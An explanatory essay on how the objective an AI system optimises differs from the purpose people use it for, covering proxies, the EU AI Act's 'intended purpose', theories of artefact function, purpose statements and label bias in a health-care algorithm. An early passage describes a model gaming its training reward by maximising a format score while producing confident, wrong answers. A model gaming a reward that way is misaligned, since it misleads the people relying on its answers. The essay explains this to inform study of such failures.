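# Objective and purpose in AI systems: how what a system optimises differs from what people use it for

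## The objective a system optimises and the purpose it serves

Developers build most modern AI systems by training them. They choose a number that a computer can calculate, called the objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system over many rounds to make that number as high or as low as possible. A system's purpose is what somebody wants it for, such as keeping an inbox clear or detecting skin cancer early. One system may have several purposes, because different people can want it for different things. Objectives and purposes mostly agree, since otherwise nobody would use the products, but they seldom agree completely, because a purpose involves people and circumstances that a formula covers only in part.

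### Loss, reward and proxy

A spam filter is one of the simplest cases. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain a key term in the EU's main law on AI, describe how one is built and used. People label emails as spam or not spam, the system learns patterns from them, and it then uses those patterns to sort new mail.

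The filter usually learns by reducing a loss, which is a penalty for being wrong. In a common design, the filter gives every message a probability of being spam, and the penalty grows with the distance between that probability and the human label. With the usual logarithmic formula, the penalty for a spam message is about 0.1 if the filter rated it at 90% and about 2.3 if it rated it at 10%. The training algorithm averages the penalty over all the labelled messages, adjusts the filter's internal numbers slightly to lower the average, and repeats. In a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, those internal numbers are the strengths of connections between simple processing units, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The calculation uses only the filter's probabilities and the human labels, and does not measure whether the filter helps the person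 who reads the inbox.

A reward is a score for what a system does, and training adjusts the system to increase that score. Developers use rewards when they have no correct answer for the system to copy but can still grade what it does. The Commission's example is a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error. Chatbots go through a similar stage of training. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

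*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, gives a small example of how it goes wrong. A model earns some reward for solving a problem and some for putting its answer in the required box. The problems are too hard for the model but the format is easy to follow, so its format score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. The model ends up producing confident, boxed answers that are wrong.

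The reward in that example was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, here the quality of an answer. Most objectives are proxies. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) attribute this to the difficulty of expressing high-level human goals precisely in mathematics, which they think is permanent. Even if it is not, a good score measures performance on the proxy, and developers still need to check whether the system serves its purpose.

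### Wiener's bottle factory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory could bankrupt its owner by making unsalable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. Output is a fair proxy for profit as long as the bottles sell, but the factory would keep producing after they stopped selling because its program didn't account for sales.

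Wiener's darker example was a machine that learns to conduct a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may arrive at a policy that wins the game but destroys the country. In both stories, the equipment does exactly what its programmers set it to do.

Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...". We would now call the purpose put into the machine its objective. Wiener had in mind machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started them, because the action is too fast and cannot be undone. The harm a bad objective does therefore depends partly on how soon somebody notices it. An owner who walked through the warehouse every Friday, for example, would lose some bottles but keep the factory.

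### The provider's purpose and what people do

Wiener wrote of what "we" desire, but a factory's owner, workers and customers may desire different things. Anyone checking a system against its purpose has to decide whose purpose counts. The legislators who wrote the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems across the bloc, chose the provider's purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as the person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for non-personal purposes, such as a bank that buys a chatbot for its customers. The customer who types into the chatbot is a user in the ordinary sense.

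The intended purpose of a system is the use its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of that use. An inspector can find it in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. There are other views of what determines a system's purpose, but this one has the advantage of relying on written evidence.

Actual use is what people do with the system. The drafters allowed for people not following the manual by defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that could be expected from ordinary human behaviour.

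### Internal objectives, external purposes

*Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, notes that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 go further and treat objectives as internal to the system, defining them as the goals of the tasks it performs. Objectives can be explicit, as when a developer encodes a cost function or a cumulative reward, or implicit, in which case an observer has to deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. The intended purpose is "externally oriented" and includes the setting and the way people must operate the system.

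The Commission illustrates this with an assistant that a company gives its staff. The assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents with high accuracy and few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department carry out certain tasks, which adds conditions that the objective lacks. The documents may need a certain length or format, and the questions have to stay within the department's field. The assistant also has to fit into a wider workflow, with suitable data and usable instructions.

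Suppose the department handles travel claims and the document set still contains last year's rules. An employee asks for the hotel limit, the assistant correctly quotes the outdated figure, and the employee books a room that the company will not pay for. The answer is a success when measured by accuracy on the documents, but it fails the intended purpose. More training would not help, because someone needs to replace the outdated file.

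Practitioners have complained that the distinction between objective and purpose is unclear. *Defining AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by Wantz, Baskaya and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Luxembourg, says the recital introduces intended purpose "somewhat abruptly". It offers a second example, a face recognition system whose objective is to match faces against a database and whose purpose might be to unlock a phone or control the door of a secure building.

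In *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, describes the EU rules on changed purposes as potentially a "massive time bomb". If a company's staff start screening CVs with a general office assistant, the company may have changed the assistant's intended purpose and taken on a provider's legal duties without realising it.

The guidelines' own wording further supports the critics. A cost function and "answering questions with high accuracy" are both objectives in the Commission's sense. The algorithm lowers the cost function, but accurate answering describes what people would like from the product, so it is partly a purpose. Implicit objectives are an even harder case. If an observer deduces the objective from the system's behaviour, the behaviour will always appear to fit it, and comparing the two cannot reveal a fault. For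 practical work, it is safer to keep "objective" for a quantity that somebody can point to in the code or the test plan. The Commission's reading is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The distinction between objective and purpose determines what counts as success. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a low loss is at best evidence of good performance.

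*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the Act's requirement that high-risk systems (those with a significant bearing on health, safety or fundamental rights) reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". When the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to work out the details, it described accuracy as the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed, and warned them not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. The paper gives the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well without ever finding a case.

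As of April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that clarifies what level is appropriate. The definition of intended purpose looks stable. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but left that definition unchanged. It also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which now depends on the component's intended purpose.

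### When the objective misses the purpose

A specification gap is the difference between what the objective rewards and what the intended purpose requires. Some gap nearly always exists, and it is often harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI systems fail, offers a useful test, which is whether optimising the objective can select behaviour that violates what the purpose requires.

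A spam filter from around 2000 shows how little it takes. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list for linguists, and trained a filter that judged each message by the words in it. If a filter deletes what it blocks, users mind losing a real message far more than they mind seeing an advertisement. The researchers therefore priced one lost message at 999 spam messages let through. Their published percentages work out at roughly these counts:

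| | Legitimate messages lost | Spam let through | Errors, all counted equally | Cost, a lost message counting as 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Basic filter | 2 | 126 | 128 | 2,124 |
| Filter that first reduces words to their base form | 0 | 175 | 175 | 175 |

If all errors count equally, the basic filter does best. When errors are weighted by how much they matter to users, it is more than four times as bad as having no filter, because of two messages. A developer who chose by error rate would choose the basic filter, and could truthfully cite its fairly impressive accuracy of about 96%.

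Androutsopoulos and colleagues decided that the filter in the bottom row was not safe enough to delete anyone's mail. It beat having no filter only when it used exactly 300 words to judge messages and learned from the whole training collection.

Their better remedy was to have the system return each blocked message to its sender with a request to send it again to a private address, so that blocking a legitimate message would be a nuisance instead of a loss. They counted that nuisance as equal to the harm of nine spam messages getting through. By that measure, the basic filter reduced the total harm to a little over a quarter of what users would face with no filter, even though it still blocked about two legitimate messages. Developers can therefore close a specification gap either by changing what the objective counts or by changing the conditions of use until what it counts is good enough.

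### When people adopt another purpose

Suppose a firm runs this filter and its personnel office receives 600 job applications by email. Somebody sorts the applicants by the spam probability the filter attaches to each message, with the lowest at the top. This is a change of use, in which people use a system for a purpose other than the intended one.

The filter is the same as before and may be doing its intended job very well. Its score reflects how closely a letter's vocabulary resembles bulk advertising, so a candidate for a sales post who writes about offers and earnings could rank low, and nobody has any evidence that the order tracks ability to do the work. The remedy for the specification gap does not help here, because weighing the two kinds of error more carefully will only produce a better spam filter. A perfect spam filter would give every genuine application the same score, so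 whatever order the personnel office sees comes from the filter's remaining imperfections.

The office needs to repeat for hiring the work that the filter's makers did for spam. Somebody has to say what the ranking is for, find relevant data, and test the result on applicants. Otherwise, the office should stop using the filter to rank applicants. Changing a system's use isn't wrong in itself, since a system can serve a purpose that its makers never considered. But the filter's original tests were about spam, so they don't show whether it ranks applicants well.

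Whether a mismatch is a specification gap or a change of use depends on what the provider has promised. If the filter's makers advertised it for sorting applications, ranking applicants would become part of its intended purpose, because sales material helps define that purpose. The same useless list would then point to a specification gap, and the makers should have tested the filter for this use before advertising it. A trained model may also fail to do what even a well-chosen objective rewards, because it has learned some other goal that happened to fit its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this third fault goal misgeneralisation.

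## Stating the purpose: whose it is and how to write it down

A specification gap can be measured only after someone has stated the system's purpose. EU law takes the purpose from the provider's documents, which is convenient for inspectors but doesn't show that the provider is the right source. Philosophers ask the more general question of what makes it true that a hammer is for driving nails. Their answers matter for AI systems because they imply different criteria for when a system has failed.

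### What the designer meant

The simplest answer is that an artefact, an object made for a purpose, is for whatever its designer intended. The philosopher Karen Neander, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry, thought it was enough that the designer "believes or hopes" the object will have an effect and selects it for that reason.

On this view it is easy to say that something doesn't work. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of an inventor whose early zipper prototype will not close. The prototype is for joining two edges of cloth, even though it has never joined any. Bug zappers are a less comfortable case, because people buy them to reduce the number of mosquitoes, but some evidence suggests that they do this badly and may even increase the number nearby. If the designer's intention fixes the purpose, a bug zapper is still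 for reducing mosquitoes, and we can say that it fails.

The main objection is that objects also have functions nobody intended. A totem pole can strengthen a group's sense of identity without anyone in the group intending it, and anthropologists would miss a lot if they considered only what people say a pole is for. Artiga replies by combining intention with history. In a clear case of function, somebody with control over the object designs, makes or uses it for an effect, and people have kept reproducing objects of that kind partly because they have that effect. The pole's influence on identity meets only the historical condition, so it would be a marginal case at most. A newly released AI system has no such history, so at first its makers' intentions are the only guide to its function.

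But there may be hundreds of makers. In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) ask whose intentions count, and whether every user can give an object a function or only engineers can. They think answering this requires looking more closely at what people do with things.

### How people use it

Houkes and Vermaas's central idea is the use plan, a series of actions, some involving objects, that a person takes to reach a goal. Filling a filter with ground coffee and pouring water into the machine are steps in a plan for making a cup of coffee. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) gives conditions for saying that an object has a function within such a plan. A person must believe, and be able to justify believing, that the object has a certain capacity and that the plan works partly because of it. The person must also have either passed the plan on to other people or received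 it from its designer, directly or through others.

Some people take an occasional high dose of aspirin for pain, and others take a low dose every day to prevent blood clots. The same tablet is a painkiller in the first plan and a blood thinner in the second. A car's exhaust fumes play no part in the plan for driving to work, so polluting is something the car does but not one of its functions.

The personnel office that ranked applicants by their spam scores had a goal and a plan, but it had no grounds for believing that the scores tracked ability. Under Houkes and Vermaas's requirement of justification, the office was therefore not entitled to treat ranking applicants as a function of the filter.

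Designers still have a special role in this theory, but almost anyone can become one. Alexander Graham Bell, who developed the first telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, counts as a designer. So do the engineers who adapted it for general conversation and a parent who uses a telephone to listen for a sleeping child.

This account may give objects too many purposes. Houkes and Vermaas raise this problem for mobile phones, which would be many things at once or nothing in particular. A chatbot that people use for emails, Spanish practice and advice about a divorce is a harder case. Houkes and Vermaas reply that society privileges some plans and attaches responsibilities to them, so a screwdriver is not a paint-tin opener even though people open tins with it. They admit that this only limits the problem, since the Rhine is properly an industrial coolant in one place and swimming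 water in another, with regulations for both. In practice, a provider can handle this by writing a separate statement for each plan that matters.

The philosopher Beth Preston gives designers less authority. In her account, as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plate's proper function is to hold food because people have kept reproducing plates for that effect. The same plate can also acquire a function from its role in a larger arrangement, such as catching water under a potted plant or pressing moisture out of tofu. Preston argues that people's intentions also come from a shared culture. For example, nobody could intend to put a plate under a plant in a society without plates.

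Preston's theory does not easily account for prototypes that do not work, because they have neither a history nor a present role. As Artiga notes, she accepts this problem because she doubts that any theory can satisfy every intuition about functions. The problem is serious for AI, because under her theory a new system could not fail its purpose before release, when a fault is cheapest to repair. Her account is more useful once people have found uses for the system that its makers never planned.

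### What the system does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, proposed in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* that the purpose of a system is what it does, regardless of anyone's intentions. Beer had waited so long for a car part that other parts of the car broke down. He guessed that the manufacturer saw its distribution system as a way to limit the money tied up in stock, but to him as a customer, it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

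Taken literally, the rule makes malfunction impossible. If a car's brakes fail to stop it, the rule implies that their purpose is to let the car keep moving, so they have not malfunctioned. Dash (2024), in *The Purpose of a System is What It Does*, accepts something close to this and recommends starting from the assumption that "the machine is never broken". The European Commission's "implicit" objectives, which an observer deduces from behaviour, have the same weakness.

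The rule can make room for malfunction in two ways, but both weaken it. One is to look at behaviour over a long period. Beer objected to people claiming a purpose that a system "consistently fails" to achieve, in Quality Digest's wording. A single failure could then count as a malfunction because it departs from the usual pattern. But a system that had never worked, such as the bug zapper, still couldn't be called faulty.

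The other way is to accept Beer's view that an observer imputes the purpose. The parts system can then work for the manufacturer and malfunction for the customer. This is more promising, but the customer can only call it a malfunction by comparing the system's behaviour with what they wanted, and they can't learn what they wanted by watching the system.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case against Beer's rule, that the purpose of a system is what it does, on Astral Codex Ten in 2025. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure as many as it can, not just two-thirds, but cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving people. People who followed the rule could no longer use the ordinary words for failure and side effects, and would gain little.

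Many readers defended Beer's slogan, abbreviated POSIWID, and Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should suspect that it is succeeding at some other purpose. Alexander agrees that we should consider this, but thinks the slogan wrongly implies that it is always the explanation. He also points out that knowing a system's purpose can help to predict its behaviour even when it usually fails. If we know that an intelligence agency exists to keep out spies, we will expect it to interview security staff, however many spies get through.

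Beer's rule is therefore better for checking a stated purpose than for replacing one. If a company says its recommender exists to inform people, but changes nothing when three years of its own surveys show that the recommender doesn't inform them, that is evidence about what the company really wants.

### Whose goals count

The people around an AI system often have different use plans for it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society as a whole, including the well-being of everyone it affects. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so the term covers both the provider and the deployer.

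A hypothetical recommender illustrates the difference between direct and social alignment. Mark builds it to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he chose was too narrow to capture what he wanted. If he learns of the effect and carries on anyway, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The code and the damage could be identical in both cases. A better objective might be enough to fix the first case, but in the second Mark has no reason to adopt one without pressure from laws, taxes or public opinion.

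Polarisation is an externality here because it affects people who have not agreed to it and are not compensated for it. Externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits many people besides its developer. Korinek and Balwit do not ask operators to eliminate the bad ones. A system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having if somebody has counted the lost jobs among its harms.

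Economists weigh such harms with a social welfare function, a formula that scores each possible outcome for society as a whole. Suppose one version of a recommender leaves viewers, advertisers and outsiders with well-being of 9, 6 and 1, and another with 5, 5 and 4. A utilitarian function adds the numbers, so the first version scores higher, 16 to 14. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the well-being of the worst-off group, so the second scores higher, 4 to 1. Choosing the formula is a moral decision, and *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (2025) makes the related criticism that conventional learning methods were never designed to express society's preferences.

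Voting does not remove the difficulty. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining individual rankings avoids such problems in general, unless one person dictates the result.

Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about which of B and C is better. A system is socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings people generally agree on. This standard is workable but fairly weak, because larger groups agree on less. Where they disagree, somebody's values have to come first. LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a judgement that depends on whose values take priority, how people make the trade-offs and how they measure the result.

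### What to write down

A purpose statement makes those choices visible. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) ask for a "sociotechnical specification" that defines whom a system should serve, what it is for, and how people will evaluate it and hold it to account. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Guided by Explicit, Pluralistic Models*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a "Purpose Statement" that identifies the intended beneficiaries, how they will benefit, and failure modes that evidence could confirm or rule out.

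A usable version has five parts:

- **Beneficiaries.** These should be particular groups, because "users" or "society" will conceal disagreements.
- **The change they want.** This describes a difference in people's lives or work. "Accurate recommendations" describes the system's output.
- **The setting.** This covers where people use the system, with what instructions and alongside what other tools.
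- **Excluded uses.** These are uses that the provider can foresee and does not support.
- **An observation that would show failure.** Somebody must be able to make it, and it should not be the number that the system optimises, or a high score would count as proof of success.

It helps to describe the change in terms that still apply when the setting varies. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting fruit into containers, which means bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one place, but apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. The paper distinguishes the purpose, which belongs to people, from the robot's internal representation of it, and treats getting the two to match as a problem to solve.

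A statement of purpose can easily be vague. *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (2025) examines how research papers on language technology present their aims. It counts a presentation as vague if it leaves out the use, the users or the goals, or if these do not fit together. For example, a presentation is vague if researchers offer a classifier as a replacement for human experts without considering who will use it. Curiosity counts as a clear purpose under this test if the researchers state it.

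The 2026 position paper goes well beyond clear wording and defines success as helping people to pursue meaningful life projects that they have chosen for themselves. It addresses several objections. One is that research should be neutral about values, but a team that trains on viewing time has already favoured one outcome over others, and a written purpose only makes that easier to see. Another is that preventing harm is enough, but by that standard a system that harmed nobody and helped nobody would count as a complete success.

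The objection about measurement is harder to dismiss. A questionnaire about meaning is another proxy, and if a company trained its system to raise the score, the system's objective would soon differ from its purpose again. This is less of a problem for modest statements of purpose, because it is easier to find out whether people regret an evening of videos than whether their lives have become more meaningful.

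Another risk is paternalism, or one ideology capturing the process. The position paper proposes that communities revise their statements through open, participatory procedures. That would make capture easier to notice, but participants can still agree on something bad. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, another position paper for the same conference, accepts that there is no single "humanity" to align with. It still argues that people's combined preferences are the wrong target, because some human values produce societies that fail.

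### A statement for a video recommender

Here is a statement for an imaginary video service. The thresholds are only examples, and a real provider would have to defend its own.

**Setting.** The system chooses videos for the home page and the "next video" slot of a free, ad-funded service. Its viewers are adults in one country who have accounts and can turn the recommendations off.

**Excluded uses.** Nobody may use the system for children's accounts, to decide who sees emergency warnings, or to work out a viewer's health, religion or debts for advertisers.

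| Party | The change they want | An observation that would show failure | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | To find videos they are glad to have watched, in the time they meant to spend | In a monthly survey of randomly chosen viewers, more than a fifth regret their last session | Platform and advertiser, over time spent; public, over false but popular videos |
| Advertiser | To gain customers who would not otherwise have bought | A random group that never sees the advertisement buys just as much | Viewer, over interruptions and private information |
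| Platform | To cover its costs and still have its viewers next year | Income stays below costs for two quarters, or fewer than half of new viewers remain after a year | Viewer, over time spent; public, over profitable but harmful videos |
| Public | To be no worse off because other people use the service | Outside auditors find that test accounts following the recommendations see more false medical claims than accounts using only search | Platform and some viewers, over what to leave out |

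The platform sells more advertisements the longer people watch, so its interests conflict with those of a viewer who wants to find a good video in ten minutes and go to bed. The statement of purpose therefore needs a rule for whose interests come first. The rule could bar the platform from releasing any change that increases income but also increases the share of viewers who regret their last session. Without such a rule, the engineers will probably settle the conflict themselves when they choose a training objective, perhaps without noticing it.

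The excluded uses settle another conflict against the advertisers, some of whom would pay well to know which viewers are in debt.

False cures are more awkward, because a viewer may enjoy a video about one and feel glad afterwards. The viewer's line would then record a success, even though a relative might be harmed by giving up a working treatment. Most people would agree that the service should not recommend such videos, so the public's line can take priority. There is no similar agreement on how much political news to recommend. Dobbe and colleagues call such cases hard choices, in which the options matter about equally but no common scale can rank them. The accurate entry for political news is "undecided", with the name of the person who will decide and the date.

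Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to treat dissent as information, especially when it is unfamiliar and challenges the specification itself. The videos' creators could object immediately, because the table has no line for them. They would probably ask for a steady audience, which would conflict with the wishes of viewers who have grown tired of their work.

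## Choosing what the system should predict

A training algorithm cannot calculate anything from a purpose such as showing people "videos they are glad to have watched", because no database records whether they are glad. Somebody therefore has to choose a target variable, the recorded quantity that a predictive model learns to predict. Data scientists call this work problem formulation. Mistakes at this stage are hard to find later because a model can predict the wrong quantity very accurately.

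### From a goal to a column of data

Choosing what a system should predict takes four steps. An employer might start with a goal, such as a sales team that performs well. That goal depends on a concept, the good salesperson, which nobody can observe directly. The employer therefore picks a measurable stand-in, such as sales, and then a recorded label for the model to learn from, such as the amount last year's database credits to each employee. Sales figures omit the contribution of a colleague who trains newcomers, and the database may credit a shared sale to whoever entered it.

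Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how this went in a real company. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American firm, one of whose subsidiaries they call CarCorp. It sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan to buy a car. The manager wanted better leads, and the team's idea of what that meant kept changing:

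| Step | What the team settled on | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep dealers as customers by sending them better leads | The borrowers' own interest in getting a loan |
| Concept | A person whom the dealer could finance | Other ideas of quality, such as whether the dealer stocked the car the person wanted |
| Measurable stand-in | Dealers' past decisions, then credit scores, because few dealers shared their decisions | Differences between one dealer's rules and another's |
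| Recorded label | Whether the credit score was above 500 | All differences among people on the same side of 500 |

CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and those came as ranges. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, which included the cutoff, so the company couldn't tell whether they were above or below it. The models did little better than chance at separating them, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later blamed the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, though nobody had originally set out to solve that problem.

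The choice of label also affected who might get a loan. Matching people to dealers by past decisions would have given most applicants some chance, but it would have repeated any prejudice in those decisions. A cut-off at 500 might have introduced dealers to borrowers they used to overlook, but it would have excluded people below it whom some dealers had been willing to finance. Passi and Barocas do not think either option is clearly fairer. They report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice, and that the available data and the cost of buying more influenced it much more than ethics did.

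### Whether the measure fits the concept

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to computer systems. They call the concept being measured a construct and the way of measuring it an operationalisation, and ask whether the measure is reliable and valid.

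A reliable measure gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. One scoring system for teachers gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Validity is about whether the measure captures the right thing, and it is always a matter of degree. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts:

- **Face validity:** the results look plausible.
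- **Content validity:** the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Arrests are a poor measure of crime in this respect, because they include false arrests and miss crimes that lead to no arrest.
- **Convergent validity:** the measure agrees with other measures of the same concept that people have already validated.
- **Discriminant validity:** it does not track something else, such as race, more closely than the concept itself does.
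- **Predictive validity:** it predicts related facts that did not go into it.
- **Hypothesis validity:** it supports what people already have good reason to believe about the concept.
- **Consequential validity:** the results of acting on it are acceptable.

Agreement between measures can mislead. Two crime-risk scores based on arrests will probably agree with each other, but both will miss crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

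A sensible measure can still give wrong results because of how it is recorded. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system assessed people's income over monthly periods counted from the date of their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments counted in the same period, appear to earn £2,000 a month, and receive too little benefit.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

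A well-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to look for the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They could see its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, which is unusual for outside researchers.

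The goal was to help the patients who would benefit. The designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest health needs, used the cost of care to measure need, and trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

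The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

However, the algorithm treated the two groups almost equally in predicting cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

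To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until patients at the margin were equally ill. Among the patients selected automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so a better label should not be expected to raise the share as much.

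Doctors' judgement corrected very little of this. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups have the same health needs, measured in points. Each point leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A but only $1,400 in group B. A programme admits anyone whose care is predicted to cost at least $14,000 a year, and the predictions are perfect.

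Someone in group A qualifies with 14,000 ÷ 2,000 = 7 points of need. Someone in group B must have 14,000 ÷ 1,400 = 10 points, so members of group B must be about 43% sicker to get the same help. In general, if a group incurs a fraction *r* of the other group's cost at every level of need, its members must have 1/*r* times the need to qualify, wherever the cut-off is set.

Ranking people by predicted cost takes places away from group B. Suppose 80 people in each group have at least 7 points of need, and the number halves with every three extra points. The programme then admits 80 people from group A and 40 from group B, whereas ranking everyone by need would give each group 60 of the same 120 places. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs would find no errors.

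This model would produce the hospital's gap of 4.8 conditions to 3.8 if Black patients incurred about 79% of White patients' costs. The comparison is only rough because some conditions cost far more than others and real scores also contain random error.

### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms that differed only in the label they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They tested each algorithm on patients who were not in its training data. The table shows the share of each outcome that fell among the patients with the top 3% of scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

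| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so accuracy could not determine which label to use. The differences in accuracy were fairly modest, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

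The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

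These figures describe the algorithm as it stood in 2019 and don't show how the products Optum, the UnitedHealth company behind it, sells today perform. That year, New York's regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that a badly chosen label was the most common cause of bias they found in their work with dozens of organisations. For instance, clinics want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but their algorithms learn from every missed appointment, including those of patients who had no way of getting there.

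Language models now produce some of the labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to language models that grade other systems' work.

### When more information makes decisions worse

An organisation that can't replace a faulty label can still choose the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the usual advice to include every available input can fail when the label is a proxy. That advice is based on the expectation that a good training method will ignore whatever doesn't help.

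Their main example is a court that wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests. Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year. Police catch half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, so the first probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If both move closer to the average next year, committing five and six offences respectively, the first can expect 2.5 arrests and the second 1.5, even though the second commits more offences.

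A model given the neighbourhoods will correctly rate the first person as more likely to be arrested again. But the second person will commit more crimes, so the extra information makes the model rank them in the wrong order for the court's purpose. A model given only the past arrests would have rated them equally, which is a smaller error.

A model trained to predict a proxy will predict the true outcome better without a given input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, that input is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. The same holds if, among those people, the input is uncorrelated with the true outcome but still changes the predictions. This version of the result assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the input.

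The reason is visible in the formula for squared error. Adding an input adjusts each person's prediction up or down, and the error on the true outcome changes by:

*average squared adjustment − 2 × average covariance of the adjustment with the true outcome*

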